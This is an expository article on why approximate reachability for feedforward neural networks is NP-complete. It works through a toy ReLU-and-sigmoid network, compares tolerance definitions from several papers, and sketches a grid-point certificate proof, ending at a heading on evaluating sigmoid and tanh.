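# Approximate reachability for neural networks: why it is NP-complete and what the error tolerance changes

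## Networks, reachability questions and the complexity classes needed

Approximate reachability for neural networks is the problem of deciding, up to a stated error, whether any allowed input drives a network's output past a given threshold. It belongs to formal verification, the branch of computer science that tries to prove that a system behaves correctly on every input, not just the ones tested. For example, in *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) analysed 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes in the speed and course of the aircraft and of a nearby intruder, and outputs either "clear of conflict" or an advisory to turn. An engineer wants to know whether a network ever outputs "clear of conflict" when the intruder is close and on a collision course. There are infinitely many such encounters, so they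 can't all be tested, but Katz and colleagues proved that none of them produces that advisory.

Complexity theory addresses how much computation such a proof takes in the worst case, and whether it takes less when a small error in the answer is allowed.

### Feedforward networks

A feedforward network is a function built from layers. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer by a weight matrix A, a bias vector b and an activation function f. The layer computes Ax + b from an input vector x, applies f to each coordinate and passes the result to the next layer. The last layer usually has no activation function. Weights and biases are rational numbers (fractions of whole numbers) because an algorithm cannot read a number with infinitely many unpredictable digits.

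Without activations the layers would collapse into a single affine map (a linear map plus a constant). Three activations matter most here:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

σ(z) = eᶻ / (eᶻ + 1)

tanh(z) = (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ) / (eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ)

The rectified linear unit (ReLU) is piecewise linear. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. The sigmoid σ and tanh are smooth functions related by tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1. The sigmoid maps the real line into the interval from 0 to 1, and tanh maps it into the interval from −1 to 1. An important difference is that a ReLU node always gives a rational output for a rational input, while a sigmoid or tanh node may not. For example, σ(1) = e/(e + 1) is irrational, so a computer cannot write it exactly as a fraction.

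Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, use a toy network that contains both kinds of node:

y = 4σ(ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₃))

For the input (1, 2, 1), the first ReLU node receives 1 − 2 = −1 and outputs 0, the second receives 2 − 1 = 1 and outputs 1, and the sigmoid node receives 0 − 1 = −1. The network's output is 4σ(−1), about 1.076.

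On the unit cube, where each of the three inputs lies between 0 and 1, the range of y is easy to find by hand. Each ReLU term lies between 0 and 1, so the number inside the sigmoid lies between −1 and 1. It reaches 1 at the input (1, 0, 0) and −1 at (0, 1, 0). Since σ is increasing, y runs from 4σ(−1) ≈ 1.076 to 4σ(1) ≈ 2.924, and it takes every value in between because the network is continuous. The range is rarely this easy to find for larger networks, because the extremes depend on which ReLU nodes are active, and the number of combinations can double with each added node.

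How fast the output can change also matters. A function has Lipschitz constant K if moving the input by a distance d never changes the output by more than K times d. ReLU and tanh have constant 1. The sigmoid has constant 1/4, because its slope σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) is largest at z = 0, where it equals 1/4. Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018) prove in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* that sigmoid and tanh layers have Lipschitz constants. They use 1/2 for the sigmoid, which is valid but twice as large as necessary.

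Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a valid K for the whole network. In the toy network, let the distance between two inputs be the largest change in any coordinate. The differences x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₃ can then change by at most twice that distance, subtracting one ReLU output from the other at most doubles the change again, the sigmoid divides it by at least 4, and the final weight multiplies it by 4. So K = 2 × 2 × 1/4 × 4 = 4. No smaller number works, because near (0.75, 0.5, 0.25), raising x₁ and x₃ while lowering x₂ at the same speed makes y grow 4 times as fast. One evaluation therefore also bounds the outputs of nearby inputs, since every input within 0.01 of the evaluated one has an output within 0.04 of the known value. The product can become very large in deep networks, though. For example, twenty layers that each double distances give a K of about a million.

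### The reachability question

Given a network N with one output, a set X of allowed inputs and a threshold t, the reachability question is whether some x in X satisfies N(x) ≥ t. The set X is typically a box or, more generally, a region defined by finitely many linear inequalities with rational coefficients. If X is nonempty, closed and bounded, N has a largest output on X, and the question is whether that output is at least t.

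For the toy network on the unit cube, the answer is yes for t = 2.9, with (1, 0, 0) as a witness, and no for t = 3. A smaller input set can change the answer. Isac and colleagues consider the box in which x₁ lies between 0 and 1, x₂ between 0 and 0.5, and x₃ between 0.5 and 1. There x₂ never exceeds x₃, the second ReLU node always outputs 0, and y ranges from 2 to about 2.924. So no input in this box gives y ≤ 1.5, although some inputs in the full cube do.

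*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) allows several outputs and any conjunction of linear inequalities on them. A few extra nodes can reduce such a conjunction to a single threshold on a single output. For example, to require that two quantities a and b are both at least 0, Isac and colleagues add nodes that compute −ReLU(−a) − ReLU(−b). Each term is 0 when its condition holds and negative when it fails, so the sum reaches 0 exactly when both conditions hold. A threshold t other than 0 needs no new nodes, since subtracting t from the output bias moves the threshold to 0.

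### Robustness as a case of reachability

Can a small change to an image change its label? This is the question of local robustness, and it fits the same mould. A classifier has one output per label, c₁ to cₘ, and picks the label with the largest output. Suppose it gives an image the label j. Let X be the box of all images in which every pixel differs from the original by at most r. For each rival label i, one more affine layer computes the difference

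Nᵢ(x) = cᵢ(x) − cⱼ(x),

and the reachability question is whether Nᵢ reaches 0 somewhere on X. If it does, the witness is an altered image on which label i at least ties with label j. If the answer is no for every rival, no image in the box has a different label. For the ten digits that makes nine questions. The formula max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a) can fold them into one, because it lets a network compute the largest of the nine differences.

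Ruan and colleagues ran this kind of analysis on networks that recognise handwritten digits. For one image of a zero, they let eight chosen pixels take any brightness. The network's confidence in "zero" started at 99.95% and, by their computation, could fall no lower than 74.36%. Confidences over all ten digits add up to 100%, so no other digit could score higher, and the margin is far wider than the search's error tolerance of 0.05. With another of their networks, changing eight pixels in an image of a nine could lower the confidence in "nine" to 1.8%.

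Other requirements reduce to reachability with a little more construction. Bollig's example of fairness is a loan decision that should not depend on gender or ethnicity. To check this, we place two copies of the network side by side and ask whether two applicants who differ only in those features can get different decisions. In all these cases, a yes answer means the network violates the requirement, and a no answer guarantees that it satisfies it.

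### Input size, P, NP and coNP

Complexity theory measures an algorithm's work against the length of its input in bits. Here the input consists of the weights, the biases, the description of X and the threshold. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) defines the size of a fraction as the number of binary digits in its numerator and denominator, plus one bit for the sign. For example, 3/8 takes seven bits. A short input can contain an extremely small number, since 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰ takes only about a thousand bits.

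The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. Linear programming, which includes deciding whether a system of linear inequalities has a solution, is in P. Bollig points out that reachability is also in P for networks whose only activation is the identity, because such a network is a list of linear equations.

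NP contains the problems in which every yes-answer has a short certificate, a piece of data that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Finding the certificate may be much harder than checking it. The standard example is 3-SAT. An instance is a list of clauses, each joining three true-or-false variables or their negations by "or", and the problem is whether some assignment makes all clauses true at once. Bollig gives the instance

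(X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ X₃) ∧ (¬X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ ¬X₃) ∧ (¬X₂ ∨ X₃ ∨ X₄).

Setting X₂ and X₃ to true satisfies the formula whatever the values of the other two variables, and this is easy to check. A formula with a hundred variables has about 10³⁰ possible assignments, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method that finds a satisfying assignment whenever one exists.

The class coNP is defined like NP, but with short certificates for no-answers instead of yes-answers. For ReLU networks, deciding whether every input in X keeps the output below t is a coNP problem because, whenever the answer is no, some input of modest length in X gives an output of at least t and serves as the certificate. There is no known way to give every safe network a short proof that it is safe.

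A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP has a polynomial-time reduction to it, meaning a translation that doesn't change any answer. It is NP-complete if it is also in NP. Since 3-SAT is NP-complete, a reduction from 3-SAT to a new problem shows that the new problem is NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would put all of NP in P, but whether such an algorithm exists is an open question.

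NP-completeness describes the worst case. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU nodes, and splitting every node into its active and inactive states would produce 2³⁰⁰ linear problems, roughly 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues could still prove properties of these networks because their solver could ignore many of the nodes during the search.

### Beyond NP: ∃R and decidability

Some problems involving real numbers seem to lack short certificates. The class ∃R, read "exists R", contains the problems that can be translated in polynomial time into asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Even a system as small as x² = 2 has only irrational solutions. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow, 2024) gives the example of the art gallery problem, which asks how few guards can see every point of a polygon-shaped gallery.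 A natural certificate would list the guards' positions, but their coordinates could be arbitrary real numbers.

Every NP problem is in ∃R. For instance, the 3-SAT clause "p or not q or r" becomes "p = 1 or q = 0 or r = 1" over the real numbers. Every problem in ∃R can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, though possibly not in polynomial time. Nobody has proved that NP and ∃R are different, but Schaefer and colleagues report that researchers usually consider it unlikely that they are equal.

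Decidability is a much weaker requirement than membership in any of these classes. A problem is decidable if some algorithm answers every instance correctly after finitely many steps, however many. The truth of statements about real numbers that use only addition, multiplication and comparison is decidable, so every problem in ∃R is decidable. The problem becomes undecidable if the statements can also use the exponential and sine functions and the constants π and log 2. Whether it is decidable when only the exponential function is added has been an open question since the 1950s, and sigmoid and tanh both contain that function.

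### How the claim arose

This line of work began in 2017, when Katz and colleagues claimed that exact reachability is NP-complete for ReLU networks with linear conditions on inputs and outputs. In 2018, Ruan and colleagues extended the question to every network with a Lipschitz constant and introduced an error tolerance ε. They claimed that this version is also NP-complete, but both their definition and their proofs have flaws. Sälzer and Lange's *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) repaired both the membership and hardness proofs for the exact ReLU case. Their 2022 revision extended membership in NP to all piecewise linear activations, but explicitly left the argument of Ruan and colleagues unrepaired. In 2023, Isac and colleagues considered both the tolerant and the exact question. They relied on the 2018 result for the tolerant question. For the exact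 question, they showed that if a network may mix ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and one logarithmic activation, even decidability depends on the open problem about the exponential function.

The claim to examine is that reachability with a positive tolerance is NP-complete for both ReLU and smooth activations, while exact reachability is NP-complete for ReLU networks but, as far as anyone knows, harder for some other activations.

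## How the tolerance enters the question

Proving or refuting that claim requires a precise definition of the tolerant question. The definition published in 2018 fails because it accepts a trivial answer, and the 2023 one fails because it is an exact question with a different threshold. A 2012 definition, written for logical formulas about real numbers, avoids both problems.

### The wordings of 2018 and 2023

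Ruan and colleagues treat reachability as a computation. Given a network N, an input set X and a tolerance ε, the task is to find an interval [l, u] that describes the outputs of N on X. Their definition puts two conditions on the interval:

l ≥ inf N − ε and u ≤ sup N + ε,

where inf N and sup N are the smallest and largest outputs on X. These conditions stop the interval from being too wide, but nothing stops it from being too narrow. Take any input x in X, compute v = N(x) and set l = u = v. Since v lies between the smallest and largest outputs, both conditions hold, even for ε = 0. In the toy network on the unit cube, the input (0, 0, 0) gives 4σ(0) = 2, so [2, 2] is a valid answer, although the outputs run from 1.076 to 2.924. Evaluating a ReLU network once takes polynomial time, so the problem as printed can't be NP-hard unless P = NP.

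The algorithm in the same paper makes the intended meaning clear. To find the smallest output, it maintains a lower and an upper bound on it and stops once the two differ by at most ε. Each end of the interval should therefore be close to the true value from both sides:

|l − inf N| ≤ ε and |u − sup N| ≤ ε.

Under this condition [2, 2] is wrong for every ε up to 0.92.

Turning such an interval into a decision loses some accuracy. Suppose we want to know whether the largest output reaches t, and we only know that u is within ε of it. The true maximum could be as high as u + ε, so we can rule out a violation only if u < t − ε. If u ≥ t − ε, we know only that the largest output is at least t − 2ε. Ruan and colleagues state an error bound of 2ε for safety decisions, which fits this calculation, though they don't derive it. The loss disappears if the algorithm always reports a u at least as large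 as the true maximum. Then u < t is enough for safety, and u ≥ t means that the largest output is at least t − ε.

Their reduction for classifiers also needs a small correction. It takes the maximum of cᵢ − cⱼ over all labels i, where j is the correct label. This maximum is never below 0 because i can equal j. Every safe image therefore scores exactly 0, which is the threshold, so even the smallest error can change the answer. Taking the maximum over only the incorrect labels, as in the robustness reduction above, lets a safe image score well below 0.

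Isac and colleagues turn the problem into a yes-or-no question. The exact version is whether sup N ≥ 0, and the tolerant version is whether sup N ≥ −ε. Read literally, the tolerant version still has a single cut-off with one correct answer on each side. Adding ε to the output bias of N gives the network N + ε, so the tolerant question about N is the exact question about N + ε. Subtracting ε converts an exact question into a tolerant one in the same way. The two versions therefore have the same complexity for every choice of activations, and the open problem about the exponential function affects both equally.

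For the toy network with threshold 2.93 and ε = 0.01, the literal question is whether the largest output reaches 2.92, and it does. But for a network whose largest output is 2.92 − 10⁻⁵⁰, the answer would have to be no, and an algorithm would need about fifty digits to determine this. Isac and colleagues' example doesn't show this problem because the toy network's output is always positive, so the answer is yes both when they ask whether it reaches 0 and when they ask whether it reaches −ε.

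### A question with a grey zone

A tolerant question needs a range of instances on which an algorithm may give either answer. Let M be the largest output of N on X. Given N, X, a threshold t and a rational ε > 0, *approximate reachability* has these rules:

- If M ≥ t, the answer must be yes.
- If M < t − ε, the answer must be no.
- If t − ε ≤ M < t, both answers are correct.

The instances with t − ε ≤ M < t form the grey zone.

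This is a special case of a problem that Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) define in *δ-Decidability over the Reals*. They start from a formula about real numbers whose variables range over bounded intervals. Its *δ-weakening* replaces every condition f ≥ 0 with f ≥ −δ and every f > 0 with f > −δ, and leaves the ranges of the variables unchanged. An algorithm for the δ-decision problem returns either "False", which means the formula is false, or "δ-True", which means its δ-weakening is true. If both hold, it may return either. The reachability question is the formula "some x in X satisfies N(x) − t ≥ 0". Its weakening is "some x in X satisfies N(x) − t ≥ −δ", and setting δ = ε gives the three rules above.

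On the unit cube, the toy network's largest output is 4σ(1) ≈ 2.9242, so the exact answer for t = 2.93 is no. With ε = 0.01, the grey zone runs from 2.92 to 2.93 and contains 2.9242, so an algorithm may answer yes or no. With ε = 0.001, the grey zone starts at 2.929, which is above the largest output, so the algorithm must answer no.

The exact answer is not required in the grey zone because a computer can usually find M only approximately, and an approximation can show that two numbers differ but never that they are equal. The proof by Gao and colleagues avoids this problem by making the comparison in the middle of the grey zone. Adapted to reachability, the method computes an estimate of M with an error below ε/4 and answers yes if the estimate is at least t − ε/2, and no otherwise. After a yes, M is above t − 3ε/4, which is more than t − ε. After a no, M is below t − ε/4, which is less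 than t. Both answers are therefore always correct under the rules. For the toy network with ε = 0.01, the estimate is compared with 2.925 and can be anything from about 2.9217 to 2.9267, so two correct programs with different rounding errors could give different answers. With ε = 0.001, the estimate is compared with 2.9295 and cannot exceed 2.9245, so the answer is always no. The hard part is computing the estimate, and Gao and colleagues also bound the complexity of that step.

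Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) use a slightly different wording in *Iterated Narrow Networks*. Their question involves a target region for the outputs and a rational δ > 0. The answer is yes if some input gives an output within δ of the region, and no if every output is more than 2δ away from it. They adopt a tolerance to avoid the decidability problems of exact verification with activations such as tanh. If the region is "at least t", the answer is yes for M ≥ t − δ and no for M < t − 2δ. This is approximate reachability with the threshold lowered by δ. The change matters when comparing results, because the same network, threshold and tolerance can get different answers:

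| Wording | Must be yes | Must be no | Toy network, t = 2.93, ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.004 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved threshold (2023) | M ≥ t − ε | M < t − ε | yes | no | no |
| Grey zone (2012) | M ≥ t | M < t − ε | either | no | no |
| δ/2δ gap (2026), δ = ε | M ≥ t − ε | M < t − 2ε | yes | either | no |

Bournez and colleagues call theirs a *promise problem*, meaning that it excludes the instances between the two cases. An algorithm may do anything on those instances, even run forever. Allowing it to run forever makes no practical difference if the algorithm has a known time limit, because it can stop when the time is up and answer no.

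A grey zone also changes what NP-complete means, because problems in NP normally have one correct answer per instance. For approximate reachability to be in NP, every instance with M ≥ t needs a short certificate that a polynomial-time check accepts, and the check must reject every certificate if M < t − ε. In the grey zone, the check may accept or reject. For NP-hardness, a reduction from 3-SAT has to map satisfiable formulas to instances with M ≥ t and unsatisfiable ones to instances with M < t − ε, because either answer is allowed in the grey zone.

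### How to read a yes and a no

Suppose that outputs of t or more are dangerous. If a correct algorithm answers no, then M < t, because it must answer yes whenever M ≥ t. This guarantees that no input in X reaches the threshold, just as a no from an exact algorithm would. A yes only means that M ≥ t − ε. It may be a false alarm, because some input comes within ε of the threshold but possibly none reaches it.

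A safety certifier can therefore accept a "no" but should investigate a "yes". If the algorithm also returns an input, the certifier can evaluate the network on it. An output of at least t confirms the violation. If the output is just below t, another input may still cause a violation, and the certifier can repeat the analysis with a smaller ε. For the toy network, reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.005 is enough, because t − ε is then 2.925 and the answer must be "no".

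In a companion paper, *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) recommend this kind of refinement for proving theorems, where a near miss has no significance. For engineering, they argue that a near miss is a useful result, since a system that becomes unsafe under a tiny perturbation is hardly safe in practice. The certifier could therefore reject the network. This seems reasonable when ε is smaller than the uncertainty in the threshold, but less convincing if someone chose a large ε just to make the computation finish.

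Somebody looking for real violations needs a yes to guarantee that M ≥ t. Asking about the threshold t + ε instead provides this guarantee, though a no then means only that M < t + ε. Gao and colleagues call the corresponding change to a formula its δ-strengthening. Running both versions with smaller and smaller ε eventually settles every instance in which M differs from t, but may never end if M equals t. If M is below t, the original version must answer no once ε is less than t − M, and if M is above t, the version with the raised threshold must answer yes once ε is at most M − t.

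An algorithm that always recognised the doubtful cases and gave a third answer, "grey zone", for them would also solve the exact question, because the exact answer is no for every instance in the grey zone and the same as the approximate answer for every other instance. Gao and colleagues prove more generally that if truth is undecidable for a class of formulas, then so is whether a tolerance of δ could affect the answer.

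Existing verification tools have the same asymmetry between the two answers. *Optimization and Abstraction* (Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues, 2019) describes a robustness verifier called Charon. It uses gradient descent to search for the input with the smallest margin, meaning the amount by which the correct label's score exceeds the highest other score. If this margin is 0 or less, the input is a counterexample. Otherwise Charon tries to prove robustness by overestimating the set of possible outputs, and if that fails, it splits the input region in two and repeats the procedure on each part. Gradient descent can miss the true minimum, so the procedure might never terminate. Anderson and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, it always terminates if it also accepts as counterexamples inputs whose margin is at most some δ > 0. A "verified" answer then still guarantees robustness,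 but a reported counterexample may be an input that the network classifies correctly by a margin of δ or less.

The δ here measures a difference in scores, not the distance between two images, so its effect depends on the scale of the scores. For example, one of the small networks in the same paper scores the correct label exactly 1 higher than the other for every input between −1 and 1. The tool must eventually verify this network if δ = 0.5, but it would report the first input it tested if δ = 1.

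### From a specification to a single output

The definition above has one output and one threshold, while a specification may combine many conditions on many outputs. Isac and colleagues give a general translation. Their Theorem 3 concerns specifications that join linear inequalities on the outputs by "and", "or" and "not". For each specification φ, they construct a network N′ with a single output and one auxiliary input s. The theorem is that some x in X satisfies φ exactly when some x in X and some s with 0 < s ≤ 1 give N′(x, s) ≥ 0. The number of additional nodes is proportional to the length of φ. The construction works from the inside of the formula outwards:

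- For an inequality, a node without an activation computes the left-hand side minus the right-hand side, so that its value is at least 0 when the inequality holds.
- For "a and b", the new value is −ReLU(−a) − ReLU(−b), the conjunction already described.
- For "not a", the new value is −s − a.

The rule for "not" needs the auxiliary input s because the opposite of a ≥ 0 is the strict inequality a < 0, which holds exactly when a + s ≤ 0 for some positive s. (Isac and colleagues write ε for this input, but it is unrelated to the error tolerance.) The construction works for their example, "y₁ > 0 and y₁ ≥ y₂", where the only negation applies directly to an inequality.

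There is no separate rule for "or", so "y ≥ 0 or y′ ≥ 0" has to become "not (not y ≥ 0 and not y′ ≥ 0)". Here the printed construction breaks. Take an input with y = y′ = −0.1, which satisfies neither condition, and set s = 0.2:

1. Each inner "not" gives −0.2 − (−0.1) = −0.1.
2. The "and" gives −ReLU(0.1) − ReLU(0.1) = −0.2.
3. The outer "not" gives −0.2 − (−0.2) = 0.

The output is 0, which counts as a yes, although the correct answer is no.

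The proof relies on choosing s small enough for all the negations at once. For s ≤ 0.1, the network's output here is negative. But N′ gives a yes if *any* allowed s works, so one bad value is enough to cause a false yes. A large s makes the inner "not" fail to detect that y is negative, and the outer "not" turns this failure into a success. With s = 1 the output is 0.8, so the error isn't a borderline effect. In general, the construction gives a false yes whenever some input makes y and y′ both negative with |y| + |y′| ≤ 1.

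The theorem itself survives, because there is a simple repair, and both parts of it are in Gao and colleagues. The first step is to push every "not" inwards until it reaches an inequality. "Not (a and b)" becomes "(not a) or (not b)", "not (a or b)" becomes "(not a) and (not b)", and "not f ≥ 0" becomes −f > 0. No negations remain after this. The second step is to compute "and" as a minimum and "or" as a maximum. ReLU nodes can compute the maximum with the formula given earlier, a + ReLU(b − a), and the minimum with a similar one:

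min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b)

The value a must also pass through the ReLU layer unchanged, which works because a = ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a). Each "and" or "or" therefore adds three ReLU nodes, and the size of the new network is still proportional to the size of the old one plus the length of φ. A sigmoid network gains some ReLU nodes at the end, so results about networks with only smooth activations don't automatically carry over to specifications of this kind. In the counterexample, max(−0.1, −0.1) = −0.1, and the answer is no.

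After the repair, the combined output is at least −ε exactly when the specification holds with every inequality relaxed by ε. This follows by working through the formula from the outside in, because a minimum is at least −ε exactly when both of its arguments are, and a maximum is at least −ε exactly when at least one of its arguments is. A tolerance of ε on the single output is therefore the same as the ε-weakening of the specification.

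For instance, Isac and colleagues consider the property that the toy network's output lies between 0.5 and 0.75 or between 0 and 0.25. The combined output is

max(min(y − 0.5, 0.75 − y), min(y, 0.25 − y)).

On the unit cube, y is never below 1.076 and the combined output never exceeds about −0.326. The answer is therefore no for any tolerance up to 0.32. But a tolerance this large would change the property considerably. At ε = 0.125, the two relaxed intervals already meet at 0.375, leaving no gap.

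Isac and colleagues' formula for "and" is stricter than the minimum. The value −ReLU(−a) − ReLU(−b) is the negative of the total shortfall, so a tolerance of ε on the output limits the *sum* of the violations to ε. With a = b = −0.006 and ε = 0.01, the minimum is −0.006 and passes, while the sum is −0.012 and fails. The two formulas give the same answer to the exact question and differ only when a tolerance is allowed. For a specification with a hundred conditions, the sum allows an average violation of at most ε/100.

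Rescaling an inequality has a similar effect. The conditions f ≥ 0 and 1000f ≥ 0 are equivalent, but a tolerance of 0.01 allows f to fall short by 0.01 in the first and by only 0.00001 in the second. A stated ε therefore means little without the units of each inequality. If a specification mixes an angle in degrees with a distance in metres, someone has to decide how many metres of error are as acceptable as one degree.

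### Strict inequalities

Bollig builds reachability formulas only from strict inequalities joined by "and", whereas Isac and colleagues start from non-strict ones. For exact questions, this choice can change the answer. If N(x) = x and inputs range from 0 to 1, the input x = 1 satisfies N(x) ≥ 1, but no input satisfies N(x) > 1.

With a tolerance, the choice between strict and non-strict inequalities hardly matters. Suppose that ε = 0.01 in this example. The largest output is 1, which equals the threshold t, so the non-strict question requires a yes. The strict question requires a yes only if the largest output exceeds 1 and a no only if it is at most 0.99, so either answer is acceptable here. An algorithm can therefore replace every strict inequality with its non-strict version, provided it uses tolerance ε/2. The smaller tolerance handles a largest output of exactly t − ε, where the strict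 question requires a no but the non-strict question with tolerance ε allows either answer.

This also saves a node by removing the need for the auxiliary input s. Because s ranges over an interval that excludes 0, including it makes the input set of N′ not closed, and N′ may then come arbitrarily close to an output value without ever attaining it. After the replacement, the input set is X again, so this problem disappears if X is closed and bounded.

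### Tolerance at the output and at every neuron

So far the network has computed its output exactly, and the tolerance has applied only to the comparison with t. Isac and colleagues point out that a more intuitive definition of approximate verification would allow an error in the value of every neuron, and they leave open how the two definitions are related.

Whether a solver applies the tolerance to each neuron or only to the output can depend on how the problem is written down. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) describes the standard encoding of a piecewise linear network as a logical formula. The formula is a conjunction of constant-size constraints, one for each node, that link the node's value to the values in the layer before. When a solver applies the δ-weakening of Gao and colleagues to this formula, it replaces each equation f = 0 separately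 with |f| ≤ δ. Each neuron may then deviate by δ from its correct value, and later layers can amplify the deviations. If the formula instead contains the whole network as one composite function, in the single condition N(x) − t ≥ 0, only the output gets a tolerance.

The toy network shows how large the difference can be. Written out node by node, it has seven equations: two for the differences x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₃, two for the ReLU nodes, one for the input of the sigmoid, one for the sigmoid and one for the output. Let every equation be off by up to δ = 0.001, and take the input (1, 0, 0):

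- The difference x₁ − x₂ can rise from 1 to 1.001, and the first ReLU output to 1.002.
- The second ReLU output can fall from 0 to −0.001, a value that no real ReLU node produces.
- The input of the sigmoid can then reach 1.002 + 0.001 + 0.001 = 1.004.
- The sigmoid's output can reach σ(1.004) + 0.001 ≈ 0.7328.
- The final output can reach 4 × 0.7328 + 0.001 ≈ 2.932.

This exceeds the threshold of 2.93, so a solver may answer yes. With a tolerance of 0.001 on the output alone, the solver had to answer no.

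In both versions, a no means that the original formula, without any weakening, is false. A yes with output tolerance means that some input produces an output of at least t − ε. With per-neuron tolerance, it means only that the solver has found node values that are nearly consistent with each other, and the network's true output on the same input may be more than δ away from t. It is therefore important to run the network on the input that the solver returns.

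We can convert between the per-neuron and output tolerances by tracking how errors grow. In the earlier example, twenty layers each double distances. If every layer also adds an error of up to δ, the total can reach (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁹)δ, or about a million times δ. Guaranteeing an output tolerance of 0.01 would then require a per-neuron tolerance of about 10⁻⁸. Writing this number takes only about twenty more bits than writing 0.01, so the conversion barely lengthens the input. However, it can greatly increase the running time of a solver that slows down as 1/δ grows.

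The more appropriate version depends on where the error comes from. Output tolerance suits a threshold that is somewhat arbitrary, such as a minimum confidence of 75%. Per-neuron tolerance is closer to a device that computes each node slightly wrongly, though this version assumes the errors are independent and as bad as possible. Errors in the weights differ from both, because a weight multiplies the value it acts on, so the resulting error depends on the input.

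## Why a yes-answer has a short proof

Approximate reachability belongs to NP because an input can serve as the certificate. If some input makes the output at least t, we can check this by evaluating the network on that input. An exact check is difficult because the best input may have coordinates with infinitely many digits, and because a computer can only approximate the output of a sigmoid network, even at a rational input. The tolerance is large enough to cover the errors from rounding the input and approximating the output.

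### Guessing a grid point

Let X be the unit cube with n coordinates, and let K be a Lipschitz constant of N when the distance between two inputs is the largest change in any coordinate. Let p be log₂(2K/ε), rounded up to a whole number. Cut every side of the cube into 2ᵖ equal pieces, and take the midpoints of the resulting cells as grid points. Naming a grid point takes p bits per coordinate, since we only have to say which piece it lies in. The procedure is:

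1. Guess a grid point g.
2. Compute a number v that differs from N(g) by at most ε/4.
3. Accept if v ≥ t − ε/2, and reject otherwise.

Suppose first that M ≥ t. The cube is closed and bounded and N is continuous, so some input x* has N(x*) = M. The nearest grid point g differs from x* in every coordinate by at most half a piece, which is at most ε/(4K). So N(g) ≥ M − ε/4 ≥ t − ε/4. The computed v is then at least t − ε/2, so the check accepts g.

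Now suppose that M < t − ε. Every grid point g is an allowed input, so N(g) < t − ε and v < t − 3ε/4. The check therefore rejects every guess. In the grey zone it can accept or reject, since either answer is allowed.

The second case leaves ε/4 of the tolerance unused, so we could halve the number of grid pieces per side and accept any value of at least t − 3ε/4. This would save one bit per coordinate.

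In the toy network, K = 4. With ε = 0.01, 2K/ε is 800 and p is 10, so a certificate has 30 bits. The grid point nearest to the best input (1, 0, 0) is (2047/2048, 1/2048, 1/2048), where the output is about 2.9235, compared with 2.9242 at the best input. For t = 2.92, the check accepts any computed value of at least 2.915, so it accepts this point. For t = 2.935, the computed value must be at least 2.93, but it can't exceed 2.9268, so the check rejects every certificate.

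A 28-by-28 image has 784 pixels. With K = 10⁶ and ε = 10⁻³, 2K/ε is 2 × 10⁹, so each pixel takes 31 bits and the whole image takes 784 × 31 = 24,304 bits, about three kilobytes. The grid has 2²⁴³⁰⁴ points, too many to try, but checking one takes a single evaluation of the network.

The proof stays short when ε is written in binary. Tightening the tolerance from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ adds about ten bits per pixel. Even ε = 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ adds only about 1,000 bits per pixel, roughly the number needed to write ε itself.

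Other boxes need log₂ s extra bits for a side of length s. If X is a bounded region with slanted faces, the nearest grid point may fall outside it, so we round the weights of an average instead of the coordinates. The best input x* is a weighted average of at most n + 1 corners of X, and these corners have coordinates of polynomial length. Rounding the weights while keeping them nonnegative and summing to 1 gives a nearby point that is still in X.

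This certificate works for any activation function that a computer can approximate quickly. For exact ReLU questions, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* uses a certificate that lists which ReLU nodes are active instead of giving the input values.

### Deep networks and the size of K

The Lipschitz constant of a deep network can be enormous, but the certificate depends only on its logarithm. If the layers have at most w nodes and all weights lie between −2ᵇ and 2ᵇ, one layer multiplies distances by at most w2ᵇ, because each node adds up at most w weighted inputs and ReLU, sigmoid and tanh never increase a distance. For L layers this gives

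log₂ K ≤ L(b + log₂ w).

For a network with 100 layers of 1,000 nodes and weights of absolute value up to 1,024, K could be as large as 2²⁰⁰⁰, and a certificate for a 784-pixel image has about 1.6 million bits. The network has about 100 million weights, so its description is hundreds of times longer than the certificate. The argument works with any valid K, not only the smallest.

This depends on the activation having a bounded slope. If each layer squared its input instead, a network with L layers would compute x raised to the power 2ᴸ, whose slope at x = 2 takes about 2ᴸ bits to write. With 100 such layers, K would be too long to write down.

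Rounding errors grow through the layers just as per-neuron errors do. Let layer i multiply distances by at most Kᵢ, where we use 1 if the true constant is smaller, and let the computer add a rounding error of at most η in every layer. The error after layer i then satisfies

eᵢ ≤ Kᵢeᵢ₋₁ + η.

The total error after L layers is at most LPη, where P is the product of all the Kᵢ. Keeping it below ε/4 takes about log₂(4LP/ε) binary digits after the point, which is again polynomial in the length of the input. In the example with twenty layers that each double distances, 32 binary digits are enough for ε = 10⁻³.

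Bournez and colleagues use the same recursion to replace a network's ReLU layers one by one with approximations built from smooth activations. They give the earliest layers the smallest error allowance when later layers magnify errors.

A ReLU network with rational weights can be evaluated exactly, without rounding. Each layer lengthens the common denominator of the values by at most the length of that layer's description, so the output is a fraction of polynomial length.

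### Evaluating sigmoid and tanh

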